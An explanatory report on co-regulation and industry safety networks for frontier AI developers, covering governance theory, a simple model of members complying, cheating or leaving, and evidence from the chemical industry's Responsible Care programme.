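# Co-regulation and industry safety networks for frontier AI

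## What co-regulation and industry networks are

In co-regulation, an industry or a private body writes or applies rules for companies, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. An industry safety network is a lasting arrangement through which competing companies share safety research or incident reports, or agree on common safety practices. The chemical, nuclear power and aviation industries have had such networks for decades. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to form them in 2023.

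A handful of rival companies build frontier AI. Their staff know more than anyone else about what the models can do and where they fail, but a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals that time to get ahead. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators on the premises that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If these premises are right, a government that writes detailed rules alone will probably write poor ones. Leaving the matter to the companies would mean relying on developers whose caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

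*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with many co-authors, similarly described industry self-regulation as an important first step that was unlikely to be enough without government. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which makes this view more interesting than if it came only from academics, though the paper notes that co-authorship does not mean endorsing every claim. It proposed a process for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and a way to ensure compliance, such as licensing or a supervisory authority with the power to punish. A network of companies can plausibly supply much of the standard-setting and some of the information, but would find it harder to ensure compliance.

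### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and applies its own rules without being legally required to. Film ratings in the United States work this way. An industry board assigns the ratings, and no law requires studios to submit their films, but many cinemas will not show a film without a rating.

Television advertising in Britain is an example of co-regulation. An industry committee writes the advertising code, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, approves it. The Advertising Standards Authority, which advertisers fund through a levy, rules on complaints. If a broadcaster ignores its rulings, the Authority can refer the broadcaster to Ofcom, which can fine it or take away its licence.

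Under direct regulation, the government makes and enforces the rules without an industry body. For example, a legislature passes a food hygiene law, and a public inspector visits restaurants unannounced and can close their kitchens.

These labels describe who does the regulating, but they are a poor guide to how much force a rule has. In this report, a rule is binding if a company would be worse off breaking it, or leaving the body that made it, than following it. The expected loss depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the penalty. By that test, a statute with a trivial fine does not bind a large company, while a film rating that no statute requires may bind a studio tightly if most cinemas won't show unrated films.

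### Policy networks and how they run

In political science, a policy network is a set of public and private organisations that depend on one another's resources and settle policy by bargaining instead of command. The British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes developed the idea from the late 1970s, in work on how central departments in London dealt with local councils. Rhodes (2017) recalls in *Network Governance and the Differentiated Polity* that the idea is based on a theory of exchange. In this theory, every organisation needs things that others hold, and one organisation has power over another to the extent that it alone can meet the other's needs.

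The theory roughly describes the leverage that frontier AI companies and governments have over each other. The companies have the models and most of the people who understand them. Governments have the power to legislate, large purchasing budgets, intelligence about hostile states, and the ability to exempt competing companies from competition law. A government that trains its own evaluators depends less on the companies for expertise, which improves its bargaining position even if it never passes a law.

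Rhodes (1996), in *The New Governance*, set out the fuller argument, in an article that Palumbo and Bellamy, in *From Government to Governance*, reprint among the key texts of the field. He had watched British governments of the 1980s and 1990s break up large public bureaucracies and hand services to agencies, charities and contractors. Home care for one elderly person could involve staff from more than six agencies. Rhodes concluded that Britain now had a third way of governing besides markets, which coordinate through prices, and hierarchies, which coordinate through orders. Networks coordinate through trust and mutual adjustment. He gave them four features:

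- The organisations depend on one another, and the borders between public, private and voluntary bodies blur.
- They keep dealing with one another, because they need to exchange resources and negotiate shared purposes.
- Their dealings resemble a game that rests on trust and on rules the players have agreed.
- They have considerable independence from the state, which can steer them only indirectly and imperfectly.

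Rhodes added the clause about steering later. In a footnote, he credits it to a colleague, Andrew Dunsire, who had complained that the original definition left no room for the state to steer. The amended definition matters more for policy. Drawing on Dutch research, Rhodes describes how officials can steer indirectly. They can find the conditions that keep joint action going, change the rules so that every member gains something, shift resources between members, or bring in new members to unsettle the old ones.

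Rhodes warns that when many organisations contribute to an outcome, nobody can say which of them is responsible for a failure, so none of them has much reason to take responsibility beforehand. He also reports an older criticism, that policy networks are a form of private government in which a privileged few shut out the public and write rules of access that favour established interests. Both worries apply to AI with little change. The trust he describes between network members applies less well, because he drew largely on public services, where members did not usually compete for customers.

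Rhodes admitted that the literature of 1996 had almost nothing on the conditions under which networks work. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis (2008) tried to fill that gap. They define a network narrowly, as three or more legally autonomous organisations that work together towards a collective goal as well as their own. A network is effective, in their definition, if it achieves something its members could not have achieved alone. They leave open who it should be effective for, since members, funders and the public may each want something different.

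They then distinguish three ways to run a network. In the simplest, the members govern it together, through regular meetings or informal effort, with no separate staff. In the second, one member leads and makes the main decisions for the rest. In the third, the members or a government set up a separate administrative body whose only job is to run the network. *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019) applies this scheme to the semiconductor industry and notes that the separate body has an advantage when members are rivals, because as a non-profit it does not compete with the companies it coordinates.

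Which form suits a network depends, on Provan and Kenis's account, on four conditions.

| Condition | Members govern together | One member leads | Separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Thin among members, who deal mainly with the leader | Moderate, and members keep watch on the body |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
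| Need for skills at network level | Low | Moderate | High |

On the last condition, some networks can rely on the skills their members already have, but others need someone to do work that belongs to no single member, such as negotiating with governments or handling confidential reports from all of them.

Frontier developers do not match any one column exactly. There are few of them, which favours running the network together. But they distrust one another commercially, and the shared work is demanding. It includes storing reports about dangerous model behaviour securely and running tests that no member can skew in its own favour. A lead company would have authority over its competitors, who are unlikely to accept that for long. A separate body seems to fit best, and the companies chose that form when they founded the Frontier Model Forum.

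Provan and Kenis offered these conditions as propositions, based on the literature and their own observation of networks, many in health and social services. A systematic review, *Modes of network governance revisited*, examined the empirical papers that cite their scheme and concluded that it had grown into an established research agenda over fifteen years. This uptake is good evidence that scholars find the categories useful, but weaker evidence that a network of AI companies would behave as the table predicts.

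The theory is limited in one respect, because Provan and Kenis take it as typical that members' conformity to network rules is "purely voluntary". A well-run secretariat can make cooperation easier and cheaper, but it can do little about a member that has decided to cheat.

### Putting the state behind private rules

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, is the standard work on how regulators can combine cooperation with punishment. It addresses this problem by proposing enforced self-regulation, in which the state requires each company to write its own safety rules. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then pays for an internal compliance group to check its conduct, and the agency checks that group. If managers overrule the group, its head has a legal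 duty to tell the agency. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

The advantage of this approach is that the people who know the plant or the model write the rules, which can differ between companies and change quickly. The drawbacks are that an agency must read and judge many private rulebooks, and that a clever company can write rules that look strict but require little of it. Ayres and Braithwaite reserved the term "co-regulation" for schemes in which an industry association regulates under government oversight, and treated the company-by-company version separately. Both fit the wider definition above.

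Schuett and colleagues rely on the same division of labour. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They advise governments to start by requiring companies to follow broad safety principles, to have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies do so, and to urgently build up expertise in government. Specific rules can follow as knowledge grows. If regulators lack the skill even to judge adequacy, the argument for leaving detail to the companies is much weaker.

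Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion, where most cases end. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then prosecution, then suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent revocation. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. This follows the tit-for-tat strategy from game theory, in which a player cooperates first, punishes cheating, and forgives when the other side cooperates again.

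The middle steps are important because a regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely do so. Closure destroys jobs and angers customers, and companies know this. Smaller sanctions let the regulator respond in proportion to a small breach and keep the threat of the next step believable. The most severe sanction must still be available, since persuasion at the bottom works partly because everyone can see the harsher steps above it.

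Repeated friendly contact between a regulator and a company risks capture, where officials come to serve the industry they oversee. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group, such as a union at a workplace or an environmental organisation near a chemical plant, all the information the regulator receives, a seat at the negotiating table, and the same right as the regulator to bring a case. Other groups could compete for the seat, to keep the group holding it from being captured too. This proposal addresses Rhodes's worry about closed networks more directly than anything in his own article. It is harder to apply to frontier AI, because a full incident report might explain how to misuse a model. Vetted staff from the group could still read such reports in confidence, but whoever does the vetting would have some control over who the critics are.

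All of this assumes that the state has already legislated. Companies often organise before then, and the usual explanation is that they fear what the state will do if they don't. Political scientists call this threat of state action the shadow of hierarchy. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) examined whether voluntary agreements by industry in European environmental policy need that shadow to emerge and to work. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

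The threat of legislation does not always make self-regulation succeed. Meyer, a researcher at the London School of Economics, studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and ship. The European Commission threatened legislation, the companies found the threat very credible, and public bodies had a comparatively high degree of control over the private process. According to the theory, self-regulation should have succeeded under these conditions, but it failed. A credible threat therefore seems to give companies a reason to act without guaranteeing that they can agree. Agreement is probably hardest where a rule burdens some members more than others, because those who would lose most may prefer to risk legislation.

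### What a government can do

Between leaving an industry alone and regulating it directly, a government has at least seven tools for helping a network form or work:

- Convening: officials call the companies to one table with an agenda and a date, which spares each of them the risk of making the first offer to its rivals.
- Funding: the state pays part of the cost of joint work, as the US Department of Defense did when it matched members' contributions to Sematech, the semiconductor research consortium that Whetsell and colleagues studied.
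- Competition-law clearance: the competition authority or the legislature tells rivals in advance which exchanges it will not treat as collusion.
- Protection for shared information: lawmakers shield incident reports from public disclosure or from use in lawsuits, so that a company does not hurt itself by admitting a failure.
- Recognition of standards: a regulator accepts compliance with the network's standard as evidence that a company has met a legal duty, or a public buyer asks for it in contracts.
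- Compulsory membership: a statute forbids a company to do business unless it belongs to the industry body, which turns expulsion into closure.
- The threat of law: ministers or legislators say that they will impose stricter rules if the industry's own rules fail.

The tools differ in how they affect a reluctant company. Convening, money, clearance and confidentiality make cooperation easier, but a company that never wanted to cooperate can ignore them all. Recognition of a standard rewards companies that follow it and may shut others out of some business. Compulsory membership and a credible threat affect even companies that would rather stay away, but they require the most political effort from a government.

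### How well frontier AI suits a network

Cooperation is easier when there are only a few companies, because they can meet often and will notice if one is absent. They also partly share a reputation, since voters and legislators alarmed by one company's model will probably be angry at the others too. Each developer therefore has some interest in how careful the others are.

Their technical problems overlap as well. Anderljung and colleagues describe dangerous capabilities that can arise unexpectedly and that developers may miss, and the difficulty of preventing misuse once a model is publicly available. A test of whether one company's model can help design a weapon will probably work on another's with some adaptation, and sharing it gives away less than sharing a training method. But a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so a company may not want to share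 it.

However, competition gives developers a reason to skip checks, because delay is costly, and the temptation grows as rivals catch up. Fast product cycles also make rules harder to maintain and enforce. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles last longer but cost more to enforce. A network can revise a standard faster than a parliament can revise a statute, but someone still has to check compliance again for each new model.

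Companies and countries outside a network also limit what it can achieve, because its safeguards bind only members. Anderljung and colleagues point out that models can spread quickly, including through open release, and members' safeguards do nothing about copies that others hold. A government can threaten legislation only against companies within its jurisdiction or market. If members bear the cost of caution and customers can go elsewhere, membership becomes more expensive each time an outsider catches up.

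The small number of firms also has drawbacks. Two or three dominant members can write standards that suit their own products and burden smaller rivals, and a government that depends on those same companies for its most capable AI will hesitate to support expelling one of them.

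## When members comply, cheat or leave

An industry network can fine a member that breaks its rules, but the member can resign instead of paying. How much a network can demand therefore depends partly on how much the member would lose by resigning. The one-period model below is an illustration devised for this report, with invented figures. It covers one company that already belongs to a network and can follow the rules, break them in secret or leave.

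### A one-period model

The model has five terms:

- b is what the company gains from membership, such as shared research or a better name with customers.
- c is what following the rules costs it, including testing and delayed releases.
- p is the probability that someone catches a company that breaks the rules.
- F is the penalty for a member caught cheating.
- x is the exit cost, meaning what the company loses by leaving on top of losing b.

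A company that complies ends up with b − c, and one that leaves ends up with −x. A cheat keeps the whole of b if nobody notices. If the network catches it, it can pay and stay, which leaves b − F, or resign, which leaves −x. It will pay only if F is no more than b + x, so getting caught costs it the smaller of those two amounts. On average, cheating yields b − p × min(F, b + x), and the company complies when

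c ≤ p × min(F, b + x).

Suppose that c = 40, b = 30, x = 10 and F = 100, all in millions of dollars, and that p = 0.5. Complying yields 30 − 40 = −10, and leaving also yields −10. A company caught cheating would resign, which costs it 40, rather than pay the fine of 100. Cheating therefore yields 30 − 0.5 × 40 = +10, so the company cheats. A larger fine would not deter it, because it would still resign rather than pay.

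Suppose a law makes membership a condition of doing business, as in American stockbroking, and x rises to 500. The company would now pay the fine, so cheating yields 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −20 and the company complies.

| Case | Comply | Cheat | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary network, F = 100 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Voluntary network, F = 1,000 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Voluntary network, F = 100, certain detection | −10 | −10 | −10 |
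| Compulsory membership, F = 100 | −10 | −20 | −500 |
| Compulsory membership, F = 60 | −10 | 0 | −500 |

Once leaving is expensive, the size of the fine matters again, because the company goes back to cheating if the fine is 60. With a fine of 100 and an even chance of detection, any x above 50 is enough, so the exit cost doesn't have to be ruinous.

In this model, a member never does worse by cheating than by leaving, because it can still resign if the network catches it. A full membership list is therefore poor evidence that members follow the rules.

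Without changing x, a public authority can also impose a fine that the company still owes after resigning. The expected fine is then 50, more than the cost of complying, even if x is only 10. But the company could resign before breaking any rule, so the legal duty has to cover non-members too.

### Where the gains from membership come from

Economists call something a "club good" if a group can keep it from non-members and one member can use it without leaving less for the others. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members promise to do more than the law requires. The club good is the programme's reputation. Some customers, investors and regulators would like to reward cleaner companies but can't tell which ones they are, and a credible label helps them choose. Members may pay a small fee, but most of the cost of earning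 the label comes from meeting the programme's standard.

On this account, much of b comes from outsiders and depends on their trust in the label. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" that protect this trust: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. A stricter standard makes the label worth more but attracts fewer companies, so a laxer one may do more good in total if many more companies join.

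Some benefits of a network also reach companies that never joined. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons" when outsiders judge one firm by the conduct of another. As with a shared fishery, each firm can damage the common reputation at the others' expense. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which draws on a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its quality depends on the worst contributor.

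In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. They measured how other firms' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. Afterwards the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent. It became negligible after the industry launched its self-regulatory programme, Responsible Care, at the end of 1989.

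The drop was concentrated in accidents at members' plants, which is some evidence that the programme contributed to it. Barnett and King also looked for signs that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found none, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other change in the period. They suggest that members reassured outsiders by giving them more information, which doesn't necessarily mean that the members' plants became safer.

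Members received no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. In the model, this benefit is not part of b, because a company that leaves keeps it. A shared reputation can explain why rivals set up a network, but it gives each of them little reason to obey the rules.

### Which terms a government can move

The seven government tools described earlier work on different parts of the calculation.

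| Tool | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | c | Companies that commit together lose less business to one another |
| Funding | b or c | Grants for members raise b, and paying for tests lowers c |
| Competition-law clearance | b and F | Members can share more, and may be free to penalise one another |
| Protection for shared information | c and p | Admitting a failure costs less, so more failures come to light |
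| Recognition of standards | b | Membership helps to prove compliance or win public contracts |
| Compulsory membership | x | A company that leaves has to close |
| Threat of law | x, in some cases | Leaving costs more if the stricter rules would apply only to non-members |

Barnett and King note that competition law often forbids industry bodies from controlling and sanctioning their members. Without clearance, F may therefore be close to zero.

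The threat of a new law is weaker than it looks if the law would apply equally to every company. If legislation would cost each company 200, and one company's cheating makes it 5 percentage points more likely, the threat adds only 10 to the expected cost of cheating. The company in the voluntary network would still cheat. The threat is much stronger if officials promise to exempt members in good standing, because a company that leaves then faces the new law alone.

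Governments can also raise b by relaxing regulation for members, but this has two problems. Nash found that the government-run voluntary environmental clubs offering the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, likely because agencies ask for more in return, so c rises with b. Relaxing regulation can also weaken monitoring. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had promised participants no special treatment, yet their inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent while those of non-participants rose by 8 per cent. If a network's own checks are weak, fewer official inspections make members who cheat less likely to be caught.

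### Rivals, weak checks and easy standards

The cost of compliance, c, depends on what rivals do, although it has been treated as fixed so far. Suppose that 15 of the 40 is spent on testing and the other 25 is business lost to companies that skip the tests. In the voluntary network, the company complies if c is no more than 20. It therefore complies if all its rivals follow the rules, because c falls to 15, and cheats if they don't, because c stays at 40. The same network, with the same fines and inspectors, could end up with either widespread compliance or widespread cheating. Convening can move it towards compliance, unless a capable developer stays outside and keeps c high for the members.

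Weak monitoring affects who joins as well as how members behave. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separate the decision to join from the later decision to follow the rules or shirk. A company with a c of 40 and a b of 30 would lose money by joining and complying, but gain 10 on average by joining and cheating. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the average gain would rise to 26. The result is adverse selection, in which the scheme attracts companies that want its good name but don't intend to follow its rules. Researchers suspected this had happened in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

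Adverse selection can also lead honest members to cheat, even if the scheme's rules and fines stay the same. Once customers learn that the label means little, b falls. If it drops from 30 to 10 while p stays at 0.5, the most that a company will spend on compliance falls from 20 to 10. A member with a c of 15 used to comply but now does better by cheating.

The members may also write the standard themselves and choose one that costs them little. If c is 5, every company in the voluntary network complies and very little changes. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compared the rules of more than 400 programmes worldwide and found large differences in quality. Members could shirk even a strong standard if monitoring was weak, and programmes with weak standards could claim improvements they did not deserve. A high compliance rate therefore means little unless someone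 has also examined what the standard requires.

Potoski and Prakash warn that a standard's sponsor can earn a reputation for strictness and then quietly dilute the rules, because reputations change slowly. Companies fear the opposite, that the sponsor will tighten the rules once they have joined and can't easily leave. Making it hard to leave therefore helps to keep members but may deter other companies from joining. One remedy is to make the rules hard to change in either direction. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that helped to develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members.

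### What outsiders add

Members have a reason to check whether their rivals are cheating, but also a reason to keep quiet, because a public scandal could hurt them all. Employees, users and independent researchers have less reason to protect the industry's reputation, and they may notice things that inspectors miss. Suppose that a network's inspectors catch half of all breaches and outsiders catch 40 per cent of the rest. The chance of detection, p, then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Under compulsory membership with a fine of 60, this raises the expected fine from 30 to 42, which would be enough to make a cheating company comply. With compliance costs this high, better monitoring wouldn't stop the company cheating in the voluntary network, because it can leave and so would lose at most 40 by getting caught.

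Outsiders can also influence the standard by helping to write it. Potoski and Prakash report that the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American forestry industry programme, set up an external review board of 18 independent experts. Giving outsiders authority over rule changes makes it harder for members to lower c by weakening the rules. A board that can only comment does much less to prevent this, and a board whose members the industry picks may do nothing. In frontier AI, people who can judge a safety test often work for a developer or hope to, so there are fewer independent candidates for such a board.

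Consumers tell pollsters that they will reward responsible companies but often don't, partly because each can leave the expense to others. Investors may punish a company for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining. In that case, managers see membership as a cost of doing business. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article on the Tuck School of Business website, Andrew King reports that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

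### When self-policing changes conduct

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies' promises to regulate themselves led to better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

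The result on surveillance fits the model well. Watching a plant raises p, and watching its competitors lowers c, since a rival that can't cut corners is less of a danger to a compliant plant. The result on threats doesn't fit, because in the model a larger penalty may fail to help but never makes cheating more attractive. Explicit threats may displace a company's own sense of obligation, or companies under threat may sign up to placate the regulator without ever intending to change. These explanations are hard to separate in data on real plants, where regulators choose whom to threaten, but either would be a reason to distrust pledges that companies make under pressure and nobody then monitors.

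Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' sense of obligation but can't replace traditional enforcement. The finding about poor compliers supports this conclusion, because those are the companies whose behavior a government most needs to change.

### What the model omits

The model covers one period, but real members deal with one another for years. In a single period, a company with a compliance cost (c) of 25 would cheat, since it will spend no more than 20 on compliance. But honest membership is worth 5 a year to it, and if it expects three more such years, the risk of losing them is enough to make it comply now. Repetition would not make the company in the original example comply, because it loses 10 in every year that it does.

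The model also omits norms and professional pride. Engineers may refuse to release something they think is dangerous, whatever the fine, and people who regularly meet their counterparts at other companies may come to want their respect. Potoski and Prakash describe a sociological school of thought in which such pressures, more than audits and penalties, keep members in line. They treat whether norms are enough as an open empirical question. In the model, pride would act as a private penalty for cheating that applies even when nobody else finds out. Pride probably weakens when a company is short of money or its safety staff have little influence over releases.

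The model's most serious omission for frontier AI is uncertainty about what is safe. It assumes that everyone knows what the rules require and that following them reduces the danger. A developer may run every test in the standard and still miss a harmful capability, or break a rule because it misread an ambiguous result in good faith. Some companies also lack the skill or staff to comply, and for them training may do more good than a fine. Heavy penalties can backfire by discouraging companies from reporting honest mistakes.

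## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant in December 1984 killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called it a problem for the whole industry, and other chemical companies soon agreed. Barnett and King write that insurers became reluctant to cover any business connected with chemicals, even if it posed no hazard to the public.

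The public, too, judged chemical companies as a group. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could therefore do little to protect its own reputation.

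The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, introduced Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

### What members had to adopt

Members signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and customers' handling of products.

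The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. Nash adds that at first only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how any individual company was doing. The programme had no deadline until 1996, when the board told members to have every practice in place by the end of 1999. The programme also began to pass the names of slow companies to a board committee, whose members urged those companies to do more.

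The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one, partly because of competition law. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, so the approach had some effect. But the chance of detection and the penalty in the compliance condition set out earlier were both close to zero.

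### Members' pollution

*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), an Australian report to the Criminology Research Council, identified collective action problems in the programme. King and Lenox later measured them using data from the Environmental Protection Agency. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the agency, which puts the figures in a public database. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Members of the programme owned roughly a third of the facilities.

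King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally release given its size and line of business, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that amount. Their outcome measure was how much a company's score improved from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation of the yearly changes, but statistically significant. After the programme began in 1989, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so an association could truthfully have cited the falling total even though it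 deserved no credit for the decline.

King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership slowed companies' environmental improvement. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

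The more serious difficulty is that companies chose whether to belong. If companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join, members would pollute more than non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. If Dow joins for that reason, later changes in pollution at the Louisiana plant can be used to estimate the effect of membership. The method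 fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants.

With this correction, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase offset roughly four years of decline.

That figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the sample and the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covering 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The evidence that joining made members pollute more is therefore mixed, but there is much better evidence that joining did not substantially reduce pollution,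 since even the most favourable end of that interval is only a 2 per cent reduction.

### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. Their companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also published in 2013, combined pollution data with federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. It covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001 and found 304 such accidents.

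In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants and non-members had 1.12. But members' plants also differed in size and in the hazards they handled. To isolate the effect of joining, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so those with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and joined more often. They considered this a fair test because the equipment that removes such pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls. The method would overstate the programme's benefit if companies that rebuilt their plants to meet the emissions rules also made them safer.

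On this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69 per cent. For accidents closely related to the programme's codes, the reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or about 86 per cent. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

These numbers are probably too large. They imply that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at actual non-members. They also imply 6.70 code-related accidents per 100 plants, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This figure is more believable and would still be a worthwhile improvement.

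### Why accidents could fall when pollution did not

An accident at a chemical plant costs its owner money. Barnett and King found that an average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the company responsible about 1.4 per cent of its share value within five days. If an employee died, the company lost a further 2.6 per cent. It also has to pay for repairs, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. These costs give a company its own reasons to prevent accidents, so it may need only a reminder to do so.

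Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that Responsible Care got senior managers to pay attention to safety. It made chief executives sign a yearly safety report, required plants to audit themselves, and held regional meetings where executives from leading companies pressed those from lagging ones to improve. Once senior managers paid attention, workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the ones in danger. Much of the improvement came from better organisation, which is fairly cheap.

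Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant, often years later and in ways that nobody can trace to one company. Some of the chemicals in the federal database had no emission limits, so emitting less of them saved a company nothing in fines. Reducing emissions usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process. The programme asked members to spend this money for the benefit of others, with no penalty if they didn't.

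The two 2013 results are therefore compatible, and the explanation fits what economists would expect. But it is an interpretation made after the results, and the accident estimates are imprecise. If the interpretation is right, a voluntary network of AI companies should do better at preventing failures that quickly damage the company responsible, such as the theft of its model, than at reducing harms spread thinly across the public.

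King and Lenox offer a related explanation for the lack of progress on pollution. Fishermen who share a fishery suffer directly if they overfish it, so an agreement that protects their income has to protect the fish. Chemical companies shared a reputation, which their association could protect by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. This would explain why accidents stopped hurting other companies' share prices once the programme began, as Barnett and King found, even though the studies of pollution found no benefit from membership.

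### Dirtier companies and the threat of expulsion

Responsible Care is the usual example of adverse selection in industry programmes. In 1990 its members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they released more toxic chemicals than normal for their size and line of business. Companies that joined later also tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out.

However, most members already belonged to the association, for its lobbying and other services, when the board made Responsible Care compulsory. Companies that left were also dirtier on average than non-members, and King and Lenox found no sign that polluters were rushing to join or that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations. The working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger provides better evidence. Before they corrected for the choice to join, membership was associated with considerably higher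 pollution per employee. The correction removed between three-quarters and six-sevenths of this gap. Most of the gap seems to have reflected which companies belonged, with only a small and uncertain part due to what they did as members.

Cleaner companies had a less obvious reason to stay in a programme that sheltered dirty ones. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which uses ten years of data from the chemical industry, suggests that companies took part to maintain an institution that benefited the whole industry, rather than to get a benefit reserved for members. This explanation makes most sense for a company as large as DuPont, which bears so much of any damage to the industry's reputation that it may gain from protecting that reputation even if others contribute nothing.

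*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. It draws on Lenox and Nash (2003), who compared four trade association programmes by whether the association could expel members and concluded that explicit sanctions can help a programme avoid adverse selection. Nash describes how the four programmes worked around 2000.

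| Programme | Required for membership? | Outside checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory | Suspension and expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | No, and about a third took part | None yet | None beyond mild peer pressure |

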